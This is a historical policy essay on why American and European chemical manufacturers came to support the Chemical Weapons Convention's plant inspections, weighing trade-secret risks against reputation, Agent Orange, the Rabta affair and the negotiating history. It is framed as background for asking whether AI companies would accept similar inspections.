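# Why the chemical industry supported inspections of its own plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether AI companies would do the same

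## The treaty, its inspections and the trade secrets at stake

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Member states must destroy any chemical weapons they hold and let international inspectors into commercial chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones. The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In each member state, a government office called the National Authority collects declarations from companies and deals with the OPCW.

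Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, arms control had barely affected private industry. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles opened two contractor-run plants in the United States to Soviet inspectors, and nuclear safeguards covered a fairly small number of civilian sites. The convention was the first arms control agreement to affect more commercial facilities than government or military ones, as the US government noted in *Chemical Industry Issues*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Major American chemical companies supported it even though they feared for their trade secrets. Their reasons bear on whether companies that develop artificial intelligence would support inspections of their own sites.

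### Why a weapons ban reaches commercial plants

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink. A single reaction step turns it into sulphur mustard, the "mustard gas" of the First World War, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. A factory that supplies thiodiglycol to ink makers therefore has the main ingredient of a chemical weapon.

The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress of the treaty's effects on industry, that nearly all the chemicals used to make warfare agents, like thiodiglycol, also go into lawful products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. Chemical weapons can be made with ordinary commercial equipment, whereas a nuclear weapon requires a large, specialised and costly industrial base. Reconnaissance satellites also cannot easily distinguish chemical weapons production from lawful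 chemical production.

The negotiators banned toxic chemicals according to their purpose, because a ban on the chemicals themselves would have shut down much of the industry. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this rule, the "general purpose criterion". A toxic chemical, or a precursor to one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose that the treaty permits, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The rule also covers poisons that nobody has yet invented. But inspectors can't determine a chemical's purpose from a sample. To learn what a tonne of thiodiglycol is for, they have to ask how much the plant made, where it went and what the buyer did with it, and companies usually keep some of that information confidential.

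### The three schedules

The general rule is too broad to show inspectors where to go, so the treaty also contains three lists, called schedules. They identify the chemicals that companies must declare and inspectors may check, and rank them by the danger they pose as weapons and the extent of their civilian use. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Companies that produce other organic chemicals in bulk also have duties under the treaty. The table combines the treaty's criteria with examples and early estimates of affected American plants from the Office of Technology Assessment.

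| Category | Main grounds for listing | Examples | US plants above the reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past use as a weapon, or a high risk of such use; little or no peaceful use | Sulphur mustard, sarin, VX, ricin | A few makers of toxic cancer drugs, among others |
| Schedule 2 | Significant risk; no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol, the hallucinogen BZ | 200 to 300 |
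| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon, or some risk of it; often large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride | About 1,000 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | On none of the lists, but made in quantity | Many ordinary carbon compounds | At least 10,000 |

The ranking depends on more than toxicity. Armies used phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, yet both are on the third list because industry makes them in very large volumes and closely controlling every user would be unworkable. Thiodiglycol is much less poisonous than either, but it is on the second list because it can be made into mustard gas.

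The Schedule 2 duties apply to companies that process or consume a chemical as well as those that make it. This brought in firms in plastics, cars, aerospace, electronics, paper and photographic materials that did not think of themselves as part of the chemical industry. Many small producers did not know that the treaty would apply to them. When the US arms control agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the subject in early 1993, only 110 took part.

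### Routine and challenge inspections

A routine inspection is a visit to a plant that its government has already declared, and it does not imply that anyone suspects a violation. The inspectors check that the plant is not making warfare agents, that its quantities of listed chemicals fit the declared use, and that none of the material is going to a secret site. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a typical team to have six to ten members, including a chemical engineer, a process engineer and an analytical chemist.

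Inspectors have three methods. The simplest is to look for the corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment that production of warfare agents would probably need. A government willing to risk its workers, however, could use standard equipment and replace it as it corroded, so inspectors may also call for samples. Sensitive instruments can find traces of an agent in the production line, in the waste stream or even on the walls. Because someone hiding production might clean the line beforehand, or run a closely related commercial product through it to confuse the analysis, inspectors can also audit the records. They make a rough comparison of the raw materials consumed with the product made and shipped, which would show a gap if thiodiglycol were missing.

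For Schedule 2 plants, the host state and the OPCW normally negotiate a facility agreement that specifies in advance which areas, records and sampling points are open to inspectors. Notice periods and the quantities that trigger a visit vary by schedule.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of violating the treaty may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility or location in that state, declared or not. The accused state must admit the team. Under an arrangement called managed access, it may still protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty, provided it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority and within 12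 hours.

SIPRI describes the challenge inspection as a "safety net" for cases that the routine system misses. Most chemical companies were less likely to face one than a routine inspection. A government that demands a challenge inspection is publicly accusing another of cheating, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought states were unlikely to take that political risk over a declared plant already open to routine visits. Even routine visits to any one plant would be infrequent, because more than 25,000 plants worldwide would be liable to inspection and inspectors could carry out at most a few thousand inspections a year, only some of them in private industry.

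### The negotiations, 1984–1997

Governments wrote these rules in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. The conference had 40 member states and made decisions by consensus, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but it left countries free to produce and stockpile them and had no means of checking compliance. Work on a fuller ban began in 1968 and moved slowly until 1984.

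- **April 1984:** US Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty with systematic on-site inspection. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, according to the Federation of American Scientists in FAS's *CWC Timeline*, yet it became the basis of the talks. The conference also gave a committee the task of working out a convention that year.
- **1984–1992:** The committee kept a "rolling text", a joint draft that it updated each session. Agreed wording went in plainly, and disputed wording went in brackets.
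- **1986–1991:** The United States and the Soviet Union held parallel talks, exchanged details of their stockpiles and committed themselves to verified destruction.
- **1991:** The threat of Iraqi chemical attack in the Gulf War, after Iraq's actual use of such weapons against Iran in the 1980s, gave the negotiators a reason to finish.
- **3 September 1992:** The conference concluded the treaty.
- **13 January 1993:** The convention opened for signature in Paris. The United States and 129 other countries signed that month, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).
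- **29 April 1997:** The convention entered into force, more than two years after the earliest date its terms allowed.

### What a chemical trade secret is

A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, process, device or formula that its owner keeps from competitors. The wider term in the treaty debate was "confidential business information", which also includes costs, suppliers, customer lists, production schedules and marketing plans.

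A chemical company's trade secrets are often in how it makes a product rather than in the product itself. The basic methods for making most bulk chemicals were published years ago, but one producer may have a better catalyst than another, a more effective order and timing for adding ingredients to the reactor, a slightly different pressure at one step, or a way of recovering more of the solvent. Such details might improve yield or purity only slightly, but that can determine which firms are profitable when they compete on price.

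The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons why much of this know-how is not patented. American law grants patents only for inventions that are new, useful and not obvious, so a better way of running a known process may not qualify. A patent's owner must also publish a detailed description, which a rival may use to develop something similar. Finally, many countries did not protect intellectual property or did not enforce the laws they had, so some American companies believed that publishing a patent did little except help others copy the invention.

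They relied on secrecy instead, which is cheap but easily lost. A patent at the time gave its holder 17 years of exclusive rights, even against someone who made the same discovery independently. Trade-secret law offers no such protection, and the owner must take concrete steps to keep the information confidential. A company can sue for theft, but it has to prove that the theft took place, and often the first sign is a foreign competitor's similar product at a lower price. Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia manufacturer, spent more than five years tracing the theft of a latex paint formula to an Australian competitor, which according to company officials was copying the product "molecule for molecule".

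### How an inspector could learn one

The inspectors' methods are also, unfortunately, good methods for industrial espionage. To a layman the inside of a chemical plant is a tangle of pipes. A chemical engineer who knows what to look for can read a good deal from it:

- gauges and instrument panels may show the exact temperature and pressure at which a process runs;
- piping diagrams, together with a walk through the plant, may allow an engineer to work out flow rates and other process conditions;
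- labels on containers and shipping documents may give away the purity of the raw materials and the names of key suppliers;
- residue from a valve or seal, taken to test for warfare agents, may contain traces of other products made in the same equipment;
- plant records may contain anything from process instructions to customer lists.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought records were arguably the greatest risk. It also cites a 1992 study that the research institute SRI International did for the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade body. The study examined reports that companies already had to file with domestic regulators, and concluded that a trained engineer could combine individually harmless data with other available information to reconstruct a company's technology. In 1990, Monsanto had tested at a Louisiana plant whether treaty inspections could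 allow the same kind of reconstruction.

American chemical companies were used to visits from their own regulators. But treaty inspectors would come from many countries, including commercial rivals of the United States, and would answer to an organisation outside American law. Inspectors had to understand chemical production, so many would come from chemical companies and might plan to return to them. An inspector might join a team to spy, or might find something valuable by chance and sell it later. Industry officials also worried that honest inspectors would accidentally reveal a secret while discussing their work with colleagues.

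### How much exposure inspections would add

Some evidence suggested that theft of trade secrets was already a problem for the industry. In 1992 a committee of the American Society for Industrial Security, a professional body for corporate security staff, sent a questionnaire on stolen business information to 5,000 companies in many industries. Eight of the 11 respondents from the chemical industry (73 percent) reported attempts to take proprietary information, compared with 49 percent of all respondents. Those eight reported 21 incidents, six of which cost them a total of $86.25 million. Thieves most often took customer lists, prices and details of manufacturing processes. Foreign firms or governments were involved in 35 percent of the chemical incidents.

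These figures are very weak evidence. About one in twenty companies replied, 246 in all, and the Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that victims of espionage were arguably more likely to return the form. Eleven firms are too few to represent an industry with roughly 20,000 plants in the United States. The respondents gave no costs for the other 15 incidents and did not explain how they had calculated the losses in the six. The survey does show that some chemical companies were losing valuable information before any treaty inspector had visited them.

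Because of this existing exposure, the office judged that inspections "may only marginally increase the threat". A foreign company that wanted a particular secret would have to get someone onto the OPCW's staff and then onto the team inspecting the right plant, where that person would work under escort and within agreed limits. Bribing or hiring a current or former employee would almost certainly be easier and cheaper. In the survey, current or former employees had taken part in 37 percent of the chemical incidents. The argument is sensible, but it was a forecast made before the OPCW had inspected anything.

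The forecast also covered the industry as a whole, and the risk varied between companies. A large manufacturer with many products could survive losing one process to a competitor. Some small custom producers depended on their skill in a single type of reaction, and the office acknowledged that a look at an unusual arrangement of their equipment might give a competitor what it needed.

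## American manufacturers' change of position, 1978–1990

Part of the American chemical industry successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that this part of the industry had produced poison gas during the First World War. Sixty years later, the industry was helping to write the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would send foreign inspectors into its own plants.

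The United States ratified the protocol only in 1975, although the last years of delay had a different cause. The Nixon administration sent it to the Senate in August 1970, and the Foreign Relations Committee held it for more than four years because the administration maintained that the ban did not cover tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, described the dispute in testimony printed in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). The herbicides would soon cost their manufacturers a great deal of money.

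### Vietnam, Love Canal and Bhopal

In the early 1960s chemical companies and the Army were still close. Chemical companies funded the Armed Forces Chemical Association, a group of officers and executives that lobbied alongside the Army Chemical Corps for more spending on chemical and biological warfare. The Pentagon's annual research budget for the field rose from $35 million in 1959 to $158 million in 1964, according to HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, a summary of research by the political scientist Karen Winzoski. In 1962 ten manufacturers signed Pentagon contracts to develop defoliants, chemicals that strip leaves from trees and crops.

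Agent Orange was the best known of the herbicides the United States used in the Vietnam War. The United States shipped nearly 19 million gallons of herbicides to Southeast Asia and sprayed half a million acres of cropland in South Vietnam alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987). Making one ingredient of Agent Orange also produced a dioxin, which is extremely poisonous, and the federation estimated that the herbicide contained as much as 300 pounds of it in all.

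Veterans blamed dioxin for their illnesses and for birth defects in their children. Studies for the Pentagon were inconclusive, but in 1984 seven companies agreed to pay $180 million to end the veterans' lawsuit. Monsanto's share was 46 percent, or about $83 million. The companies then sued the federal government, which they had supplied during the war, to recover part of the cost, and lost.

Dow made napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to its victims and burns them. In 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations over this against Dow's recruiters on American campuses. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover napalm, because it harms people by fire rather than poison, but that distinction did not help Dow's reputation.

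Two disasters unrelated to war made matters worse. Between 1942 and 1952 Hooker Chemical, later a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum, buried about 19,000 cubic yards of toxic waste at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Developers then built houses and a school there. In the 1970s residents found chemicals oozing through their lawns, and Occidental eventually paid about $200 million towards the clean-up. In December 1984 a storage tank at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of gas that killed thousands of people. In 1989 the company agreed to pay $470 million in damages.

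### The association's policy and its work group

In 1978 the CMA, then called the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, began to support negotiations for a global ban. By the early 1990s it had 180 member companies, which owned more than 90 percent of American chemical production capacity.

At first, supporting a treaty committed these companies to very little. The United States and the Soviet Union had started talks on chemical weapons in 1977, but the Reagan administration let them lapse when it took office. Even when the administration proposed inspections that countries could not refuse in 1984, many analysts assumed the Soviet Union would never agree, and some thought the administration had made the proposal for that reason.

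The Soviet Union then began to make concessions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it accepted systematic inspection of the chemical industry in November 1986 and mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987. The federation now thought governments could sign a treaty within a year or two.

In October 1987, two months after the second concession, the CMA's board adopted a formal policy committing the industry to work for the treaty. The endorsement was qualified. A headline in *Chemical & Engineering News* that month read "CMA Urges Change in Chemical Arms Treaty".

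The association also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten major companies, chaired by Will Carpenter, a vice president in Monsanto's agricultural business. The group met regularly with American officials to discuss the unsettled parts of the treaty. The association told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a May 1992 letter that company representatives had travelled to Geneva frequently over the previous five years to consult the American delegation and others. The representatives gave technical advice on how inspectors could check a plant, and several companies let officials try out the methods at their sites.

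Carpenter was on good terms with people who had campaigned for years for a ban. In a letter of March 1990, Carpenter accepted an invitation from Meselson, a former chair of the Federation of American Scientists, to join the advisory committee of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, which the federation's research fund published quarterly (Carpenter 1990).

Companies still worried about trade secrets. Just after the board's decision, the federation acknowledged this concern and predicted that experience would ease it. It said that the Environmental Protection Agency already had a system for handling companies' confidential data, and that treaty inspectors would be able to distinguish the information they needed from proprietary information. It added that several industry spokesmen had recently made similar comments.

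### The refusal to supply the Army

While diplomats negotiated a ban, the Army was trying to make new chemical weapons, and it needed private companies to supply the ingredients. The United States had stopped production in 1969, and the Pentagon wanted to replace its old stocks, which it feared would leak, with binary weapons. A binary artillery shell carries two less dangerous chemicals in separate compartments. Firing the shell breaks the barrier between them, and they react in flight to form a nerve agent, a poison that can kill within minutes by stopping breathing.

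In December 1981 the Army invited companies to bid to produce chemicals for the nerve agent sarin. The Pentagon also asked large manufacturers whether they would make a component of VX, another nerve agent. HuffPost UK reports that they all refused. In 1983 the Pentagon then obtained $35 million for its own plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and Congress made further funding conditional on meeting production deadlines.

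Pine Bluff still depended on outside supplies of thionyl chloride, a chemical with ordinary uses in pesticides and plastics. The Army extracted what it could from stocks dating from the 1950s, but these ran out in January 1990, and it needed another 160,000 pounds (about 73 tonnes) by 2 June. Only two American companies, Occidental Chemical of Dallas and Mobay of Pittsburgh, produced the chemical on that scale, according to Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990). Both refused to sell, citing company rules against sales that contribute to chemical weapons. A Mobay spokesman told TIME that getting involved in such things was "not ethical".

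Both companies also had particular reasons to be careful. Occidental Chemical was formerly Hooker, the company that had buried the waste at Love Canal. Mobay belonged to the West German chemical group Bayer, which investigators in Cologne suspected of selling Iran equipment that could be used to make chemical weapons. American officials had spent much of the previous year accusing the West German government of letting its companies help Libya build a poison gas plant.

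While the Army was asking for thionyl chloride, the US government was also trying to keep it away from other countries' weapons programmes. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (May 1989) reported that the Australia Group, 19 countries that coordinated export controls on weapons ingredients, had added thionyl chloride in December 1988 to the short list of chemicals that every member agreed to control. The US government had later pressed a German and an Indian company to abandon a sale of 257 tons of it to Iran.

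The refusal cost the two companies very little money. Neither Newsweek nor TIME reported the order's value, but thionyl chloride is a bulk industrial chemical. Even at $10 a pound, which is surely far too high, the sale would have brought in $1.6 million. The government offered $124.5 million for the whole binary programme, much of it for state-run plants. That was about 0.04 percent of the industry's $295 billion in business in 1989, and less than the $180 million that seven companies had paid over Agent Orange.

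The companies faced some legal risk, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the government to compel them to cooperate on grounds of national security. The Pentagon considered using the act. Winzoski thinks it held back because it expected the companies to use a court battle to tell Americans that the Army, not the chemical industry, was responsible for chemical weapons.

In May 1990 the Bush administration offered to stop producing binary chemical weapons. On 1 June George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that both countries would stop making chemical weapons and begin destroying 80 percent of their stocks, according to an anniversary report by VOA, the American government broadcaster. Winzoski concludes that the companies' refusal left the administration no option but to commit fully to disarmament.

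That claim is probably too strong. Newsweek reported in April 1990 that the two governments already expected to sign deep cuts at the June summit, and the administration had not tried to compel the companies. But Bush had insisted in 1989 on the right to modernise the American stockpile, and by May 1990 the Army could not meet its production deadline without a supplier. The companies' refusal to supply the Army may well explain why he gave up new production when he did.

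The refusal is only limited evidence that manufacturers would accept inspections. Turning down an order loses a company one sale and reveals nothing about its processes, whereas accepting inspectors puts its trade secrets at some risk on every visit, for as long as the treaty lasts. Two manufacturers were willing to give up a small sale and annoy the Pentagon to avoid being associated with nerve gas, but their refusal doesn't show how much more they would have given up for the same benefit.

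### The reasons given by the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons for the association's support from 1978 onwards:

- **No stake in weapons:** American chemical companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not cost them any military business.
- **Better terms:** the association believed that it would do better to take part in the negotiations and shape the treaty than to wait and be presented with a finished text it disliked.
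- **Reputation:** industry representatives saw that strong support would be good for public relations and that opposition would do the industry serious harm.

These reasons come largely from the industry itself. The office cites a 1992 book chapter by Kyle Olson for the point about better terms. For the board's 1987 decision, it cites Olson's *The Proposed Chemical Weapons Convention: An Industry Perspective* (1988), a guest article in the *Bulletin* in which he put the companies' case to arms control specialists. Carpenter sat on the office's advisory panel. Olson reviewed the study before publication, as did a lawyer for the CMA, a lawyer for Du Pont and a government relations manager at Dow.

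The office's study and Olson's writings count as only one source on the question of motive. That doesn't make the account wrong. The office took full responsibility for its conclusions, and the people who had been involved were the obvious ones to ask.

The argument for taking part also resembles what Fred Webber, the association's president, told senators in 1997. In an extract the federation published as *Industry, business support CWC*, he said the industry had started with many of the same concerns as the treaty's critics, then worked hard to protect proprietary information and helped develop the rules for inspections and record-keeping. Webber was trying to win votes for ratification and had good reason to stress how much protection the companies had obtained, but his account fits what the work group had been doing since 1987.

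### Winzoski's argument about reputation

Winzoski puts much more weight on reputation in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Nonproliferation Review, 2011), arguing that the companies changed sides largely to repair a public image damaged by Agent Orange and other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s. An "iron triangle" is an alliance of a government agency, the legislators who fund it and the companies that sell to it. All three gain from higher spending, so such theories predict that chemical companies will lobby for chemical weapons. The companies did so in the early 1960s, and Winzoski wanted to explain why they stopped.

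Her answer draws on studies of US domestic regulation, including James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Wilson classified regulations by who pays for them and who benefits. If a rule would impose heavy costs on a few companies and benefit everyone else a little, the companies have a strong reason to organise against it and the public has little reason to organise for it. Such rules usually pass only after a scandal or crisis has roused the public. The Chemical Weapons Convention roughly fits this description, since chemical companies would bear much of the burden of inspection and everyone would benefit from a world without chemical weapons.

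According to the work Winzoski uses, companies might also support such a rule because, if it repairs their public image, it may bring them more profit in the long run than it costs. One of her examples is a medicine that the Massengill Company sold in 1937 without safety tests. It contained a poisonous solvent that killed at least 107 people.

A disaster like that also hurts careful drug makers, because customers cannot tell which medicines are safe. A government test that every product must pass restores some credibility to the whole industry. Treaty inspections could do something similar for chemical companies. After Agent Orange, few people would take a manufacturer's word that it had nothing to do with chemical weapons, but they might believe an international inspector.

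Winzoski had earlier read the same history more generously in a 2007 doctoral thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*. The thesis concluded that companies involved in defence do not always act from financial interest alone and "can pursue more enlightened ends". It drew on scientific and trade publications and on interviews with people from industry, government and universities. The two positions are compatible, since an executive may dislike chemical weapons and also want a better public image. But Winzoski reached both from overlapping evidence, so that evidence does not establish the motive very precisely.

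### Testing the explanations

The Army had stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969 and stopped spraying herbicides at the end of 1970, so the industry no longer had a stake in weapons. That explains why nobody in the industry repeated the lobbying of the 1920s, but not why companies spent years helping the negotiators, since a company with nothing to lose from a ban could have ignored the talks.

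American chemical companies had no stake in chemical weapons partly by choice, because they turned down the Army's offers of new business in 1981 and 1990. The business was small and therefore easy to refuse, but companies do not normally refuse orders just because they are small. Something else had made this business unattractive, and Agent Orange is the obvious candidate.

Agent Orange could have deterred the companies from taking another weapons contract in two ways, through bad publicity or through legal liability. They had paid the veterans and recovered nothing from the government, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against another contract even without a risk of bad publicity. Winzoski's account includes both motives. A Pentagon offer to cover all future damages would have helped to distinguish them, because companies worried only about lawsuits should have accepted it, while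 those worried about their reputations should still have refused.

The reputation explanation also fits the two most visible companies. Monsanto paid the largest share of the Agent Orange settlement, and one of its vice presidents chaired the work group. Occidental was linked to the contamination at Love Canal. But two cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence, and the Army approached Occidental only because it made thionyl chloride. A better test would compare the reputations of all ten companies in the work group with those of large manufacturers that stayed out of it.

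Concern for reputation poorly explains the amount of technical work the industry did. A public statement in favour of a ban would have earned it most of the available goodwill with almost no effort. Senior executives spent five years on the details of plant inspections, although those details meant nothing to the general public. Their effort makes much more sense if they expected the inspections to happen and wanted to limit what inspectors could see.

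The timing of the association's decisions also suggests that it was responding more to progress on the treaty than to damage to its reputation. It first backed a ban in 1978, the year after American and Soviet officials opened talks, and its board adopted a formal policy in 1987, two months after the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections. Reputation explains the 1978 decision equally well, because Love Canal became a national scandal that year. But the treaty's progress better explains the 1987 decision, which came nearly three years after Bhopal, the worst of the scandals, in 1984.

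The wish for better terms does not fully explain the change either, because it does not explain why an industry of this size did not try to stop the treaty, as its predecessors had stopped the Geneva Protocol in the Senate. The Office of Technology Assessment thought American producers were unlikely to oppose ratification openly because the public strongly supported a ban. Most plausibly, concern for their reputation ruled out open opposition, the loss of military business made that easy to accept, and the Soviet concessions of 1986 and 1987 gave them a practical reason to get involved. Winzoski is probably right about why the companies did not fight the treaty, but her argument explains less of what they did in Geneva.

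Trade may also have played a part. The office expected the treaty to eventually loosen some export controls and considered this a strong incentive for the industry.

The industry's statements are limited evidence of its motives. Mobay's remark about ethics is the least informative, because a company would have said the same whether it was acting from principle, from fear of lawsuits or on instructions from its German parent. The admission that opposing a ban would look bad is more credible, because it is unflattering to the speaker. Much of Winzoski's evidence comes from trade magazines such as *Chemical Week*, where executives were addressing one another. They may have been franker there than before a Senate committee, but they knew that outsiders could read the magazines.

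Conduct is better evidence than any of these statements, and private records would be better still. The minutes of the association's board would support Winzoski if the board talked mainly about public opinion in 1978 and 1987, and Olson if it talked mainly about the draft treaty and what inspectors might see. European manufacturers offer another check, because they had not had to settle with American veterans. If they supported inspections as readily as the Americans did, Agent Orange cannot have been essential.

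## European manufacturers and the 1989 Canberra conference

On 7 December 1987, eight weeks after the CMA's board adopted its policy on the Chemical Weapons Convention, European manufacturers issued a similar statement through CEFIC, the federation of Europe's national chemical industry associations. An industry could evidently endorse a treaty with inspections without having been through the Agent Orange lawsuit. But CEFIC may partly have been following the Americans. According to Bernauer, industry experts from the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan met in Switzerland in 1987, 1988 and 1989.

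### CEFIC and the national associations

Bernauer describes CEFIC's views as similar to those of the American CMA. The CMA had wanted trade secrets protected and no extension of the planned checks on commercial plants, and it argued that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. Most of the Western associations shared the worry about trade secrets and offered governments advice on protecting them, as well as on inspection rules, company data reporting and the future Technical Secretariat.

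The two bodies differed most clearly in how they were organised. The CMA's members were companies, and it mainly had to persuade one government, whereas CEFIC's members were national associations, each with its own government to deal with. Those governments disagreed on important points. Until September 1988, for example, France insisted on the right to keep a "security stock" of chemical weapons. Britain wanted a country facing a challenge inspection to be able to offer alternatives to full access, such as samples taken around the site, but the American draft of 1984 allowed none. The British proposal would have suited companies with secrets to protect, though Bernauer does not say that the industry was behind it.

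CEFIC also spoke for a large and varied industry. In *CWC and industry*, a CEFIC presentation from about ten years after the convention took effect, Harvey counted some 28,000 chemical companies in Europe that accounted for about 30 percent of world production.

Pugwash, an international movement of scientists interested in disarmament, arranged visits to chemical plants in West Germany and Sweden in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands and East Germany during the 1980s, according to the Indian defence institute IDSA (2012). Pugwash workshops also let industry experts talk informally with the negotiators. Bernauer nevertheless thinks that the industry became interested in the negotiations rather late, once a treaty suddenly seemed within reach in 1986 and 1987. The two accounts are compatible, because a company could show scientists around a plant without agreeing to inspections.

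There is much less evidence of what the British and German associations each thought about inspections. Bernauer lists both among the associations that were setting up checks on their members' exports in 1989, but does not report their views on access to plants. More is known about the German association, the Verband der Chemischen Industrie (VCI), than about the British one because of a scandal in Libya.

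### The Rabta affair

In the late 1980s Libya was building an industrial complex at Rabta and said that part of it would make medicines. On 1 January 1989 the New York Times, citing unnamed American officials, reported that this part was a chemical weapons factory. It also reported that Imhausen-Chemie, a company in Lahr, West Germany, had played a central role in designing it. The factory could reportedly produce 10 to 40 tons of chemicals a day, about half mustard gas and half sarin, a nerve agent. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* covered the affair almost day by day.

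Imhausen seems to have misled at least some of its suppliers. Salzgitter Industriebau, an engineering firm in a state-owned group, had planned the pipes and wiring for a drug factory called Pharma 150, which it said it expected Imhausen to build in Hong Kong. At the end of January the firm disclosed that it had found a message from Imhausen, dated February 1985, that referred explicitly to Rabta. Salzgitter's chairman said that nearly a hundred other German, European and American companies had taken part and that none really knew what was going on. Salzgitter had an obvious interest in saying so, and the message made the claim harder to believe.

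Other companies had supplied chemicals. The owner of a Belgian shipping firm admitted forging freight documents for cargoes to Libya. One shipment in 1986 reportedly included phosphorus trichloride, which the convention now lists in Schedule 3.

The West German government was slow to act. On 5 January a regional finance office announced that it had found no reason to suspect illegal exports. Six days later Chancellor Helmut Kohl conceded that the American accusations were not groundless, and in mid-February one of his ministers said publicly that Libya was building the factory to make chemical weapons. The government had received its first, inconclusive intelligence about such a project in April 1980.

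Zanders and Remacle (1991) suggest in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* that an earlier mistake may explain some of the hesitation. West German intelligence had believed for more than five years that Libya had a chemical weapons plant at Abu Kammash, with equipment from German firms. It withdrew that assessment only in October 1988. American officials lost patience and made the Rabta dispute public just before 149 countries met in Paris to discuss chemical weapons.

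Prosecutors in Darmstadt were already investigating five German firms for allegedly supplying Iraq with chemicals and equipment for its chemical weapons. VCI, the German chemical industry association, suspended Imhausen's membership early in 1989 until the company had answered the charges. Union representatives at the company demanded that its chairman resign, the federal research ministry withheld some payments, and on 27 February he announced that he would step down.

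### The turn to export controls

In February 1989 the West German government raised the number of chemicals requiring a special export permit from 8 to 17. VCI approved the change, as did the chemical workers' union, which had at first opposed it.

The cabinet also agreed to increase the staff of the main export-monitoring agency from 70 to 210 and to raise the maximum prison sentence for helping to supply chemical weapons from 3 years to 15. The economics minister, Helmut Haussmann, said the package was meant "to protect the good reputation of the German export economy". On 20 February the European Community's foreign ministers approved a common licensing rule for eight chemicals. France, Greece and Denmark had opposed a similar proposal in 1984, arguing that it was a military matter and therefore outside the Community's authority.

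In February, American, Japanese and European trade associations also hoped to set up an international early-warning system to keep companies from unwittingly becoming involved in weapons projects. If even part of what Salzgitter's chairman had said was true, honest suppliers needed such a system. By September, the associations of West Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Switzerland, Japan and the United States had set up arrangements to monitor their members' exports, or said they were about to. Bernauer gives details only of the American scheme, under which companies would review their export procedures and report suspicious orders to the government voluntarily.

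Political support for tighter rules did not last. Zanders and Remacle report that by March 1990 critics were accusing the West German governing parties of deliberately delaying the new export laws, and that some member states were resisting further proposals from the European Commission. This does not show that chemical companies caused the delays.

### Whether Rabta won support for the treaty

CEFIC issued its statement almost 13 months before the New York Times named Imhausen, so the Rabta affair cannot explain why European manufacturers first supported the treaty. Concern about reputation may still have mattered in 1987, though there is no direct evidence that it influenced CEFIC. The United Nations had confirmed Iraq's use of chemical weapons in March 1984, and several firms that had supplied Iraq later had to insist that they had not suspected anything.

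After the scandal broke, most of the industry's actions concerned exports. This was sensible, because Imhausen was accused of selling plans and equipment for a factory in another country. An inspector touring its plant in Lahr would probably have found no poison gas. Export licences and checks on customers could do more to clear a company of that kind of suspicion than inspections at home, which could do little.

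In December 1988 the United States rejected a Libyan offer to open the factory at Rabta to an international inspection. A State Department spokesperson said a single visit could not settle the matter, because Libya could remove all traces of weapons production at very short notice. Repeated inspections might have found something, so this was an argument for a treaty that required them. In February 1989 the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told parliament that export laws were no substitute for a verifiable ban.

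On 2 March, Genscher told the Conference on Disarmament that the German chemical industry would make a plant available for an international trial inspection. This offer is the best sign that the affair also made German companies more willing to accept inspections. Officials had already run a national trial on 9 February, at the height of the scandal, in a plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical. But that trial followed a working paper of September 1988, according to the government's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), and West Germany had told other delegations in early December that it was taking part. Rabta may have influenced the later offer of a plant, although a minister announced it rather than the industry.

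On this evidence, Rabta moved European manufacturers quickly towards export controls. They had endorsed the treaty before Rabta, though Rabta may have made them somewhat more cooperative about it.

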